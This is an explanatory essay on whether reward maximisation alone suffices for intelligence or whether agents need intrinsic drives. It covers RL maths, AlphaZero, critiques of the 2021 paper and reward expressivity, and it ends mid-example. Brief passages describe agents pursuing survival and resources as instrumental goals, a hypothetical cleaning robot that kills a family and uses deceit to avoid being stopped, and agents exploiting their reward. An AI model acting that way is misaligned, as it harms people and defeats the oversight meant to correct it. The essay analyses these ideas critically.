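# Is reward enough, or do capable agents need built-in drives?

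## What is the disagreement about?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, called the reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and chess and to teach robot arms to grasp. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), four researchers at DeepMind, argued that an agent maximising a single reward signal in a rich enough world would, in the process, develop perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people call intelligence.

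Other researchers think a capable agent also needs a built-in drive, such as curiosity or a desire to get better at things or to control its surroundings. Engineers care about the answer because drives take work to design and can cause unintended behavior. People who worry about advanced AI care because an agent that seeks knowledge, power or its own survival for their own sake can be expected to keep seeking them even when they don't help with its job, unlike an agent that seeks them only because they help.

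A fair amount of the argument turns on words that people use in more than one sense, so the vocabulary comes first.

### A robot in a kitchen

One of Silver and colleagues' examples is a kitchen robot. The *agent* is the robot's decision-making program. The *environment* is everything else, including the plates, the cupboards, the children and, in their formulation, the robot's own arms and cameras. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an *action*, such as opening a door or lifting a cup. The environment then returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. Silver and colleagues suppose that the reward measures cleanliness, perhaps because a person occasionally scores the room. To keep the arithmetic easy, we can instead say that the robot earns 1 for each item it washes and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which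 it chooses its actions.

The agent's aim is to make the total over time large, and most of the field computes that total as a discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards which arrive later. The best policy, written $\pi^*$, is the one with the highest expected total. Following the review *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one can write this as

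$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G], \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $R$ is the function that assigns a reward to each move from one state to the next. The expectation averages over chance, both in the kitchen and in the policy.

Suppose the robot has two options. It can rinse one cup now, for a reward of 1, and stop for the day. Or it can spend three steps opening cupboards until it finds the dishwasher tablets, then run a load of eight plates on the fourth step, for a reward of 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cup is worth 1 and the search is worth $0.9^3 \times 8$, about 5.8. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the search is worth about 0.5, so the robot does better to rinse the cup.

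To act on this, the robot needs a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as an immediate measure of performance and value as a long-run one. In the kitchen, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value of the robot's situation is 5.8 at the start, 6.5 after one cupboard, 7.2 after two and 8 with the tablets in hand, though the robot has not yet received any reward.

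It does not start out knowing these numbers. One common method of learning them, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ and revises it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

The old estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted worth of the best action $b$ in the new state $s'$. If all estimates start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the robot's estimate for running a load goes from 0 to 4 the first time it happens to run one. On the next run, its estimate for opening the last cupboard goes from 0 to 1.8 (half of $0.9 \times 4$), although opening a cupboard still earns nothing. On the run after that, its estimate for opening the previous cupboard rises to 0.81, so the reward gradually raises the estimates for the earlier actions that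 lead to it.

Before that first load, though, every estimate is zero, and the reward gives the agent no reason to open a door rather than stand still. Simple learners get round this by occasionally taking a random action. That is enough in a kitchen with three cupboards but may not be in a world with millions of doors, and much of the case for built-in drives starts from this problem.

### Task reward and intrinsic reward

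The number the robot earns for clean dishes is its *task reward*, which many papers call extrinsic reward: the number an agent receives for progress on the job its designer cares about. An *intrinsic reward* is an extra number that the agent earns for things such as novelty, learning or control, whether or not they advance the task at that moment. The simplest arrangement adds the two at every step. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) writes it as

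$$r_t = r^{e}_t + r^{i}_t$$

with $e$ for extrinsic and $i$ for intrinsic. A designer might give the robot 0.2 for every cupboard it has never opened before. The learning algorithm works only with the sum, so it treats a new cupboard as a fifth of a clean plate. There are cleverer recipes. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early one, from the start of the 1990s, in which the agent earns reward for *improving* its predictions and none for merely being right.

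The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is less clear than the names suggest. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) distinguishes them by source, with intrinsic reward coming from the agent's own history and its model of the world and not depending on external resources. Barto and colleagues think the two can't be separated simply by whether the reward comes from inside or outside. In an animal, every reward signal arises inside the brain, including the one for tasty food, which depends on hunger as well as on food. A curiosity signal likewise depends on both outside events and the animal's ability to predict them.

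Barto and colleagues also reject the idea that intrinsic reward is just learned association, the process by which a sound that regularly precedes food becomes pleasant in itself. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings other rewards. Barto and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ in degree. Eating contributes directly to an animal's reproductive success, so its reward looks extrinsic, while play contributes very indirectly, so its reward looks intrinsic. For a machine, the job its designer sets takes the place of reproductive success, and the 0.2 reward for a new cupboard serves that job quite indirectly.

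### Where a drive can sit

Philosophers make a separate distinction between *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it obtain something else, and *terminal values*, which it pursues for their own sake, even when they no longer help with anything else. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* describes a well-known claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that one can predict some of a very capable agent's instrumental goals without knowing its terminal values. They hold that such an agent will want to survive, to keep its desires as they are, to improve itself and to acquire resources. For example, staying near its charger helps the kitchen robot keep the kitchen clean, because it can't wash plates with a flat battery.

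The two distinctions together give "the robot is curious" three possible meanings when, for example, the robot opens an unfamiliar cupboard.

Curiosity may be *in the reward*. The designer added the 0.2, which anyone can see in the code. This is a built-in drive in the strict sense, an intrinsic reward that a designer or evolution put there from the start. It is a fact about the robot's training and does not settle what the trained robot pursues.

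Curiosity may instead be a means to reward. The designer rewards only clean dishes, and the robot opens doors because its value estimates for doors have risen, as they did with the tablets. A more sophisticated agent with a model of the kitchen might open them because it plans ahead, and an unopened cupboard could contain something useful. In both cases the behaviour is the same as with built-in curiosity, though nobody wrote curiosity into the code.

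Or the robot may open cupboards *as an end*. Saying that it "wants" to open them then means something testable, which is that it keeps opening new doors even when all its evidence indicates that nothing behind them will help with the dishes, and it leaves some dishes dirty to do so.

A novelty bonus in the reward might produce a robot that seeks novelty as an end, or one that loses interest once the designer deletes the bonus and training continues. A means might also become an end through long practice. How often either happens is an empirical question, and behaviour alone is a poor guide. Suppose a robot that has learned to open cupboards to find dishes is moved to a house where the cupboards are empty and all the dishes are on the counter. If opening cupboards was only a means, the robot will still open some at first, because its estimates come from the old house, and stop as those estimates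 fall. If it had become an end, the robot will keep opening them, but for the first hour its behaviour would look the same in both cases.

Designers often switch learning off when they put a system to use. The robot's estimates then stay fixed, and it may keep opening empty cupboards whatever its original reason. In that case, the difference shows only if the robot can recognize that the cupboards are empty and act on that without retraining.

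### Three claims in one slogan

People who argue over whether reward is enough tend to run together three claims:

- (a) The best policy for a simple reward in a rich world would display every ability we call intelligence.
- (b) Real learning algorithms will find such a policy from that reward alone.
- (c) Designers should therefore add no other reward.

Claim (a) describes a solution but not how to find it. Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis is of this type. They leave open how to build the agent and allow for "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They do assume that the agent has limited memory and computing power, so "the best policy" has to mean the best one it can store and run.

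Claim (b) is about learning. Silver and colleagues offer a version of it as a separate conjecture, in which they suggest that powerful learners in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

"Reward is enough" argues that intelligence should emerge under many different reward signals. This makes careful reward design look unnecessary, but the paper never quite says that it is. In a footnote, it allows the reward inside the agent to differ from the design goal, provided it serves that goal. An engineer could therefore add a curiosity bonus without contradicting what the paper says.

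Each claim can be true while the next is false. Claim (a) can hold without (b) if a policy that runs the household well exists, but a robot rewarded only for clean plates never finds it, because that takes too many lucky steps in a row. Claim (b) can hold without (c) if the plate reward alone would be enough after a thousand years of practice, but adding a bonus for new cupboards would cut that to a week. So (c) does not follow from (b), despite its "therefore". One can also doubt (b) and still favour (c), because one thinks bonuses distort behaviour. In a large block of flats, for example, a robot with a bonus for new cupboards may earn more by exploring the neighbours' kitchens than by washing up.

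Advocates of built-in drives usually dispute (b), arguing that rewards come too rarely, lifetimes are too short and learners are too small. They therefore reject (c) too. Most of them have no need to dispute (a), which helps explain how Satinder Singh could co-write both *Reward is enough* and earlier work on why intrinsic rewards help.

Other critics attack (a). The reply in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This complaint has some merit, because if every ability an animal turns out to have counts as one that its reward demanded, it is hard to say what observation would count against (a). In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to an assumption behind (a), that a single number, or scalar,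 can express what an agent ought to achieve. If it cannot, the best policy for that number may serve the wrong goal.

### Selection outside, learning inside

The word "reward" is ambiguous in another way, because two different processes can shape an agent. One is learning within a single life, in which the robot adjusts its estimates and its policy to the rewards it receives. The other is an outer process that tries out many agents and keeps those that do well. Evolution works this way, as does an engineer who trains a robot, dislikes the result, changes the reward and trains another. The *design objective* is the standard used to judge agents in the outer process. For evolution it is reproductive success, and for the engineer it is a well-kept kitchen.

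Barto and colleagues make this precise. The outer process picks a candidate reward function and an environment from some range of environments. An agent spends its lifetime in that environment, learning only from that reward function. A separate fitness function, which the agent never learns from, then scores the agent's whole history. The outer process keeps the reward function whose agents score best on average across many environments.

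On this view, the outer process should capture whatever holds across all the environments, and the inner process should learn what is particular to the agent's own. For example, closed doors hide useful things in every kitchen, so a reward for opening doors is worth building in. Which door hides the tablets varies from house to house, so each robot has to learn that for itself.

Selection can also install behaviour directly, with no reward involved, so an inborn behaviour is not by itself evidence of an inborn drive. Silver and colleagues mention the newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions.

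Suppose a young squirrel explores the wood when it is not hungry. Which claim this supports depends on what "reward" means. If it means reproductive success, which Silver and colleagues count as one possible reward signal, then the squirrel's curiosity is one more ability produced by maximising a single quantity, which supports (a). If it means the signal the squirrel learns from during its life, then evolution seems to have given it more than food to learn from, which looks like evidence against (c) and perhaps (b). Silver and colleagues use both senses. They describe a squirrel as maximising satiation, and they also suggest that fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how that brain becomes an adult's.

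Engineers cannot run selection for millions of years, so for them the question is mostly which rewards, or inner signal, to give one agent while it learns. But an engineer who keeps adjusting a robot's reward until the kitchen stays clean is running a small outer process, and may end up adding a drive for the same reason evolution did.

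## What does "Reward is enough" claim, and on what grounds?

Computer scientists usually score a program's vision on how well it labels the objects in photographs, and its language on tasks such as parsing sentences. For social skill, they use game theory to look for a strategy that no player would gain by abandoning. Silver and colleagues propose one goal in place of all these. They hypothesise that all the abilities people associate with intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that the abilities are useful for maximising it. A squirrel, for example, remembers places because this helps it find its buried nuts, which keep its hunger down.

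"Reward is enough" claims that abilities appear even when they aren't rewarded directly, because they help the agent to get something practical, such as a full stomach or a clean kitchen. The paper accepts that a suitable reward can produce any behaviour directly, for example by rewarding a program each time it names an object correctly, but its claim is not about such cases. The claim is also separate from the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that a single number can express any goal, and which Vamplew and colleagues dispute. "Reward is enough" is about which abilities come from pursuing a goal that someone has already picked.

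So far this describes only the best behaviour, and the conjecture that real learners will reach it has separate grounds. Silver and colleagues think trial and error is the most general way to maximise reward, because the designer need not understand the environment in advance. They reason that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, it must eventually show any ability its environment repeatedly calls for. The argument depends mostly on that condition, since an agent that gets stuck at a mediocre policy never acquires the abilities a better one would need. Sutton was blunt about this a few months after the paper appeared, telling the psychologist Stephen Hanson in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

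### What a simple reward calls for

"Reward is enough" argues for its hypothesis mostly by example. Suppose a squirrel's only reward is the absence of hunger. To keep hunger low, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff about where they are so that other animals don't steal the nuts. Even picking up a nut is hard, because it may be under leaves or snow and the squirrel's body changes with age and injury. A squirrel that lacked one of these abilities would go hungry more often, so Silver and colleagues conclude that maximising the reward requires all of them. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness needs enough language to predict mess from what people say, and enough social skill to encourage young children to make less of it.

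"Reward is enough" argues that the choice of reward may hardly matter, using the silly example of an agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects. At first the agent needs only to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find pebble beaches, learn how the tides move pebbles, and store the ones it has collected. To collect vastly more, it could persuade people to help, quarry stone and shape its own pebbles, or build a company that does all this.

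The pebble example supports the hypothesis better than the conjecture. Suppose a robot with a sieve gathers 1,000 pebbles a day, while a company would gather a million. Under the best long-run policy, the robot founds the company. But a robot that leaves the beach to learn about company law collects nothing for months, and the pebble count gives it no sign of progress. A learner can acquire most of the impressive abilities only by first giving up reward for a long time.

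Reward gives a reason for having an ability, which separate goals for each ability do not. A program trained to distinguish crocodiles from logs treats every mistake alike, but for an animal, the harm from a mistake depends on whether it is walking or swimming. An animal also spends energy and time when it turns its head to check for predators.

Social skill changes in a similar way. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. A reward maximiser facing someone who always plays rock will learn to play paper. Silver and colleagues argue more generally that maximising reward can do better than an equilibrium strategy because it exploits the actual opponents' weaknesses.

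### AlphaZero

The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and then learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the same way. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, and had written separate methods for each, which they struggled to combine. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss on the last move, and 0 on every move before that.

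A reward that arrives only at the end can still guide play in the middle, by way of the value function. If $p$ is the program's chance of winning from a given position, the expected final reward from there is

$$V = p \times (+1) + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

A move that increases the chance of winning from 60% to 70% raises the value from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the reward at that moment is still zero. Sutton described the value function to Hanson as the program's intuitive sense of how well it is doing.

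Silver and colleagues credit AlphaZero with new opening sequences, surprising shapes and a habit of playing safe when ahead in Go. Playing safe illustrates their thesis well. A win by half a point earns the same +1 as a win by fifty, so a player with a lead should give up points to reduce risk, and AlphaZero learned to do this without anyone programming it to be cautious. In chess, the same algorithm developed other abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile and its king safe.

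In his TechTalks reply, Roitblat points out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, and a procedure for searching the tree of possible moves. It never had to learn that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it could only make legal moves. Roitblat doubts that it could learn even Monopoly. He argues that reward can select among the alternatives a designer has supplied but cannot create them.

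This is a good objection to AlphaZero as evidence for general intelligence, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that nobody had to reward shape or caution separately. Sutton doesn't claim that learners must start without prior knowledge. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but complains that in practice researchers attached to existing human knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

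Self-play also made AlphaZero's problem easier than "zero until the last move" suggests. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, so even a beginner gets a +1 and a −1 to learn from each time. The robot that has never found the dishwasher tablets may keep opening cupboards at random without ever earning a reward. Household work also has no endpoint, unlike a game of Go, and Silver and colleagues themselves write that learning from long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

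*Reward is enough* also cites programs that learned to play Atari video games from the score and robot arms that learned to regrasp objects from a reward for successful grips, but it acknowledges that all these cases are far narrower than what an animal faces. Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), writing that agents of this type "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. This does not refute the hypothesis, but it counts against the conjecture, at least for the algorithms researchers had tried by then.

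### Other candidates for the one principle

Silver and colleagues argue against several alternatives to reward as a basic principle of intelligence, including prediction. An agent that learns to predict its observations may come to understand a good deal, but they object that prediction gives it no principle for choosing actions. A kitchen robot could predict perfectly that a plate will shatter if it lets go and still have no reason to hold on. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) prefers to define intelligence by prediction but finds the same gap, and fills it by adding an ability to benefit from the predictions.

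"Reward is enough" raises a related objection to the theory, cited from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that the brain works to minimise surprise. The paper allows that this may yield several natural abilities, but argues that nobody could direct an agent that minimises surprise towards an arbitrary goal. The agent might also never learn the social skill needed to attract a mate or the tactics needed to checkmate an opponent.

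Both answers work against the proposal to replace reward with curiosity. But most advocates of built-in drives want to add a curiosity signal to a task reward, and an agent with both still has a basis for choosing actions. So these answers don't help settle the main dispute about drives.

Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as a reward signal, so they don't treat evolution as another rival to their claim, even though it produced intelligence without anyone setting a reward. They add that designers can choose a different signal and a method other than mutation, which may lead to very different forms of intelligence.

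Human data is a more serious alternative to reward. In supervised learning, a program learns to reproduce answers that people have supplied. Silver and colleagues grant that one might imagine every human ability emerging from enough human data, but they argue that this data would not be enough for non-human goals and environments, or for behaviour that nobody has yet shown. For example, they say a huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the steps for building a nut harvester.

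The later success of large language models was awkward for "Reward is enough". These models learn mostly by imitating human text, yet they acquired a breadth that the reward-trained game players never had. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this and say that researchers largely abandoned learning from experience as a result. But they argue that imitation is limited, because new theorems and technologies lie outside the existing data. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, written by mathematicians over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning with a proof-checking system. This is decent evidence that reward can take a system beyond its human examples, but it doesn't show that reward would have been enough without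 those examples.

### Too little information in the reward?

The objection most relevant to built-in drives is that the reward, one number per step and usually zero, contains too little information to learn from. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not only from the reward. A value function turns a rare reward into frequent smaller signals, as it did in Go. An agent can also watch other agents, or learn a *model*, which predicts the results of its actions, and use it to plan.

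Before our kitchen robot's first load of dishes, the value function doesn't help, because every estimate is still zero. With a model, the robot could predict that a door will swing open if it pulls, but whether it pulls depends on how it treats things it doesn't know. Watching a person fetch the tablets would help a lot, if there is one to watch. So the reply shows that the agent has more to learn from than its reward, but it doesn't explain why the agent would go and look, which is the gap a novelty bonus fills.

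Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They say that how fast and how much it learns will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its *inductive biases*, meaning the assumptions built into the learner. They think simplifying the problem may only sidestep difficulties that any broadly capable agent has to face, and say they would rather take them on. This is a choice of research strategy, and a designer who has to deliver a robot next year may reasonably prefer another.

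### Innate knowledge and the fourth footnote

Silver and colleagues concede that some knowledge has to come before learning, since a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it has had any chance to learn how. They argue that this prior knowledge must be limited, because nobody can foresee what a long-lived agent will need. A human born in the Arctic has to know about polar bears and building with ice, one born in Africa about lions and building with mud, and either may go blind, face a war or take up farming. One brain could not hold the knowledge for every such life, so people have to learn most of what they need from experience.

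This is a good argument against building in facts about particular places, but a much weaker one against building in a drive. A drive such as "investigate what you can't yet predict" takes up very little room and is as useful on a glacier as on the savannah.

The other concession is the paper's fourth footnote, which allows the agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal. It cites work by Singh, Barto and others on intrinsic reward, which the main text also cites when discussing how a baby's brain develops. A designer could then judge the robot by how clean the kitchen is, but train it with rewards for both cleaning plates and exploring new cupboards. Cleanliness would still count as the single reward that explains the robot's abilities.

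The footnote makes the position easier to defend but less informative, because an experiment in which curiosity bonuses helped would not contradict it. "Reward is enough" leaves it to the cited work to explain why a different internal reward would ever serve the goal better, which depends on the agent's limits.

### Is the claim empty?

Roitblat argues in TechTalks that "Reward is enough" is circular. On his reading, it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to the Molière character who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

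Sutton told Hanson that a system with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If general intelligence means that ability, the claim that reward is enough for it is true by definition.

"Reward is enough" claims that almost any reward, in a rich enough environment, calls for particular abilities such as memory, perception and language. This claim could be false, because these abilities can be defined without reference to reward. For example, you can test whether a squirrel remembers where it buried a nut without knowing what the squirrel maximises.

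Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, thinks that the claim in *Reward is enough* is false. He disputes that a robot maximising cleanliness must develop language and social skill, because it could keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. A designer has to forbid this, and Glukhov thinks the designer can't leave it to trial and error, since the robot would have to try killing someone to learn that it shouldn't. Writing the prohibitions into the reward or the environment requires a human who already knows what the robot must not do.

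Glukhov's robot is a strong objection to using a simple reward in a real kitchen, but a weaker objection to the hypothesis. To get rid of a whole family without being stopped, the robot needs perception, planning and probably a fair amount of deceit, even though it has no concern for what its owner meant. This fits rather well with Silver and colleagues' claim that the ability to generate intelligence may often be independent of the goal. The example does show that their "must" is too strong for specific abilities, since the policy that scores best may not need the ability you hoped for.

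Plants are a harder case because, as Glukhov notes, they are by far the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, yet they have no language or anything much like social intelligence. If reproductive success is a reward signal and the natural world is a rich environment, why didn't plants need intelligence? Silver and colleagues could answer that they treat an agent's body as part of its environment, so a rooted organism has a different environment from one with legs, and it may not require intelligence.

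The charge of unfalsifiability does hold if "rich environment" just means one that calls for intelligence, because any agent that succeeds without intelligence then only shows that its environment wasn't rich. Roitblat sees a similar danger in explaining each ability by a need. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, the decorated spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The builders wanted arches, which created the spaces, and the decoration came afterwards. Some mental abilities may likewise be by-products, and a theory that explains every ability by a reward will be wrong about those, with no way to detect the error.

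The best way to defend the claim is to choose a reward, an environment and an ability, and predict in advance that a good learner will develop that ability. A researcher could then keep the reward fixed, make the environment richer, and check whether the range of abilities widens. AlphaZero was a small version of this test, since the same algorithm, rewarded in the same way, developed different abilities in chess than in Go. For language and social skills, "Reward is enough" offers plausible stories but no such test.

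In the AIhub interview, Sutton places reinforcement learning at the level that the neuroscientist David Marr called computational theory, which concerns what a system computes and why, but not how. People judge a framework at that level mostly by whether it leads to good questions and working systems. It seems fair to read "Reward is enough" (2021) this way, but then the evidence for it has to come from what researchers build with it.

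### What the authors did next

Silver and Sutton still cite the 2021 argument in their 2025 paper, with some caution. They write that a single reward, optimised well enough, "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence". They add that an agent pursuing one fixed signal does not seem like something people could steer towards whatever they want.

Their proposal has two parts. The first is to replace *prejudgement*, where a person rates an agent's answer before anyone acts on it, with *grounded* reward, which measures the results of acting on it. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says it was good provides a grounded reward. They think prejudgement limits an agent's performance because the agent can't discover strategies that its rater doesn't appreciate.

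The other part is a reward that changes with the user. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a single number, the reward. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. Optimisation therefore happens at two levels, with the user's feedback as the overall objective and the measured signals as the agent's moment-to-moment objective.

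In a footnote, the authors describe this as maximising one overall reward "by constructing and optimising an intrinsic reward function". In 2021 they allowed for a separate internal reward, and by 2025 they had made it part of the design. They use "intrinsic" broadly, though, and such a reward need not resemble curiosity. A heart-rate target counts because it is inside the agent and serves another goal.

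They hope the arrangement will also make the agent safer, since people could correct a bad reward before it led to disaster, as in the standard example of a machine that uses up the Earth's resources making paperclips. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. A blogger, in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that they never explain how the upper level would work, for example which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how the reward could keep adapting without the agent learning to exploit it. The objection is fair, because the 2025 paper is a sketch and reports no experiment on the scheme.

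Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the aim as a "superlearner" that finds all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills to scientific discoveries, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Such a system would be a nearly pure test of the 2021 conjecture, and a much more demanding one than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs. The announcement describes an ambition, not a result.

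The same announcement describes the agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", which again raises Roitblat's question of how much of the intelligence comes from the builders. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed would raise it too. In the Sequoia Capital interview, they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They call training on synthetic data a mistake because people have to decide what good data looks like and then fix the simulator when it turns out to be wrong. They do want agents to plan with simulators, but ones the agents learn themselves. They think an agent can never finish learning, for much the same reason Silver and colleagues gave in their example of the Arctic and Africa.

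Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start their own firm, Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. If he is right, the 2021 paper's reference to "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms" was a significant qualification.

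### Do Sutton's agents give themselves goals?

The name Oak comes from a design that Sutton presented in 2025, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises. All of the design's parts keep learning, and it continually creates new abstractions. The agent first constructs a *feature*, a property of its situation that it has learned to pick out, and then sets itself a subtask based on that feature. According to Data Party THU's *Can the OaK Architecture Unlock General AI?*, it also learns *options* (routines that it can treat as single steps), builds models of the world, and plans with them.

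So the agent sets itself problems beyond the main reward. Suppose our robot constructs the feature "the tap is running" and poses the subtask of getting the tap to run. To practise this, it needs a measure of success based on the tap, not on plates. That measure looks much like an intrinsic reward. AlphaZero had no such measure. Sutton also describes it as having sub-goals, such as controlling the king's side in chess, but those came from a value function that predicted only wins and losses.

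Whether this counts as a built-in drive depends on how much task reward the agent may give up to practice the subtask. Suppose the robot learns the tap routine while it washes dishes, and its planner uses the routine only when a running tap leads to clean plates. Then the subtask is a way of learning, and the task reward still determines what the robot does. The designer built in a procedure that turns features into exercises, not a liking for running taps. But if the robot spends an afternoon turning the tap on and off while the dishes pile up, the designer has given it something close to a drive for competence, even if the code doesn't label it as one. The same architecture could produce either behavior, depending on how the agent divides its time between practice and work.

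Sutton doesn't object to drives in principle. When Hanson told him about laboratory animals that kept pressing a lever for food even though there was a bowl of free food at the back of the cage, Sutton answered that we don't know what our own rewards are, and that they probably include intrinsic motivation. He told AIhub that people value understanding the world apart from benefits like food and drink. He still prefers to think of all this as adding up to a single number, which he calls his null hypothesis and intends to hold for as long as he can.

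## Can a single number stand for several needs?

A squirrel has to eat, drink, stay warm and avoid hawks, and it also explores when none of these needs is pressing. "Reward is enough" gives the squirrel a single reward, such as the absence of hunger. If one number can't represent several needs, a capable agent might need several built-in drives for that reason alone, regardless of how easily it learns.

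Sutton's older reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one received number. The 2021 hypothesis is about abilities, and either could be true without the other. A pebble collector might develop language even if some human goals, such as fairness, can't be written as a reward. It might also be that every goal can be written as a reward, but some rewards, such as a plant's, call for very little intelligence.

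The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if he is right and every goal can be expressed as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

### Which goals can become rewards?

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They then ask when some reward function ranks policies exactly as those preferences do. Their answer is a list of five conditions, of which the first four come from the theory of expected utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

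- *Completeness*: given any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- *Independence*: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if you like apples best and chocolate least, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to you as a banana.
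- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

The first four conditions already guarantee a number $u(h)$ for every history $h$, and you can pay the agent the change in $u$ after each event. But that payment may depend on everything that has ever happened, which a bounded agent may be unable to store. The fifth condition gives a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest experience:

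$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the event $t$ followed by the history $h$. The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ can vary from event to event, unlike the fixed 0.9 in the kitchen example.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that Markov rewards cannot express every task. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough". The paper covers three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of *trajectories* (particular sequences of states and actions). For each, it gives cases that no Markov reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent observes only its position. A reward for going north from a given square can't depend on whether the agent was already heading north.

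Another of their examples is easy to check by hand. Suppose a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall whatever it does, and its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which. Let $k_s$ and $k_m$ be the total rewards from always sweeping and always mopping the kitchen, and $h_s$ and $h_m$ the same for the hall. The acceptable policies earn $k_s + h_m$ and $k_m + h_s$, and the unacceptable ones earn $k_s + h_s$ and $k_m + h_m$. Both pairs of totals have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

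The owner's wish breaks the fifth condition, because what the robot should do in the hall depends on what it does in the kitchen. According to Bowling and colleagues, later work by Abel's group solved this problem by giving the agent a richer state. Here, the robot would need to remember which tool it used last.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the goals people have, though. The researchers also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists.

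### Food and safety

Suppose a squirrel can spend its day in one of three ways. Foraging on open ground gives it 10 units of food and no safety, while staying in the nest gives it 10 units of safety and no food. Foraging near its tree gives it 4 of each. A squirrel needs some of both, so the sensible choice is to forage near its tree.

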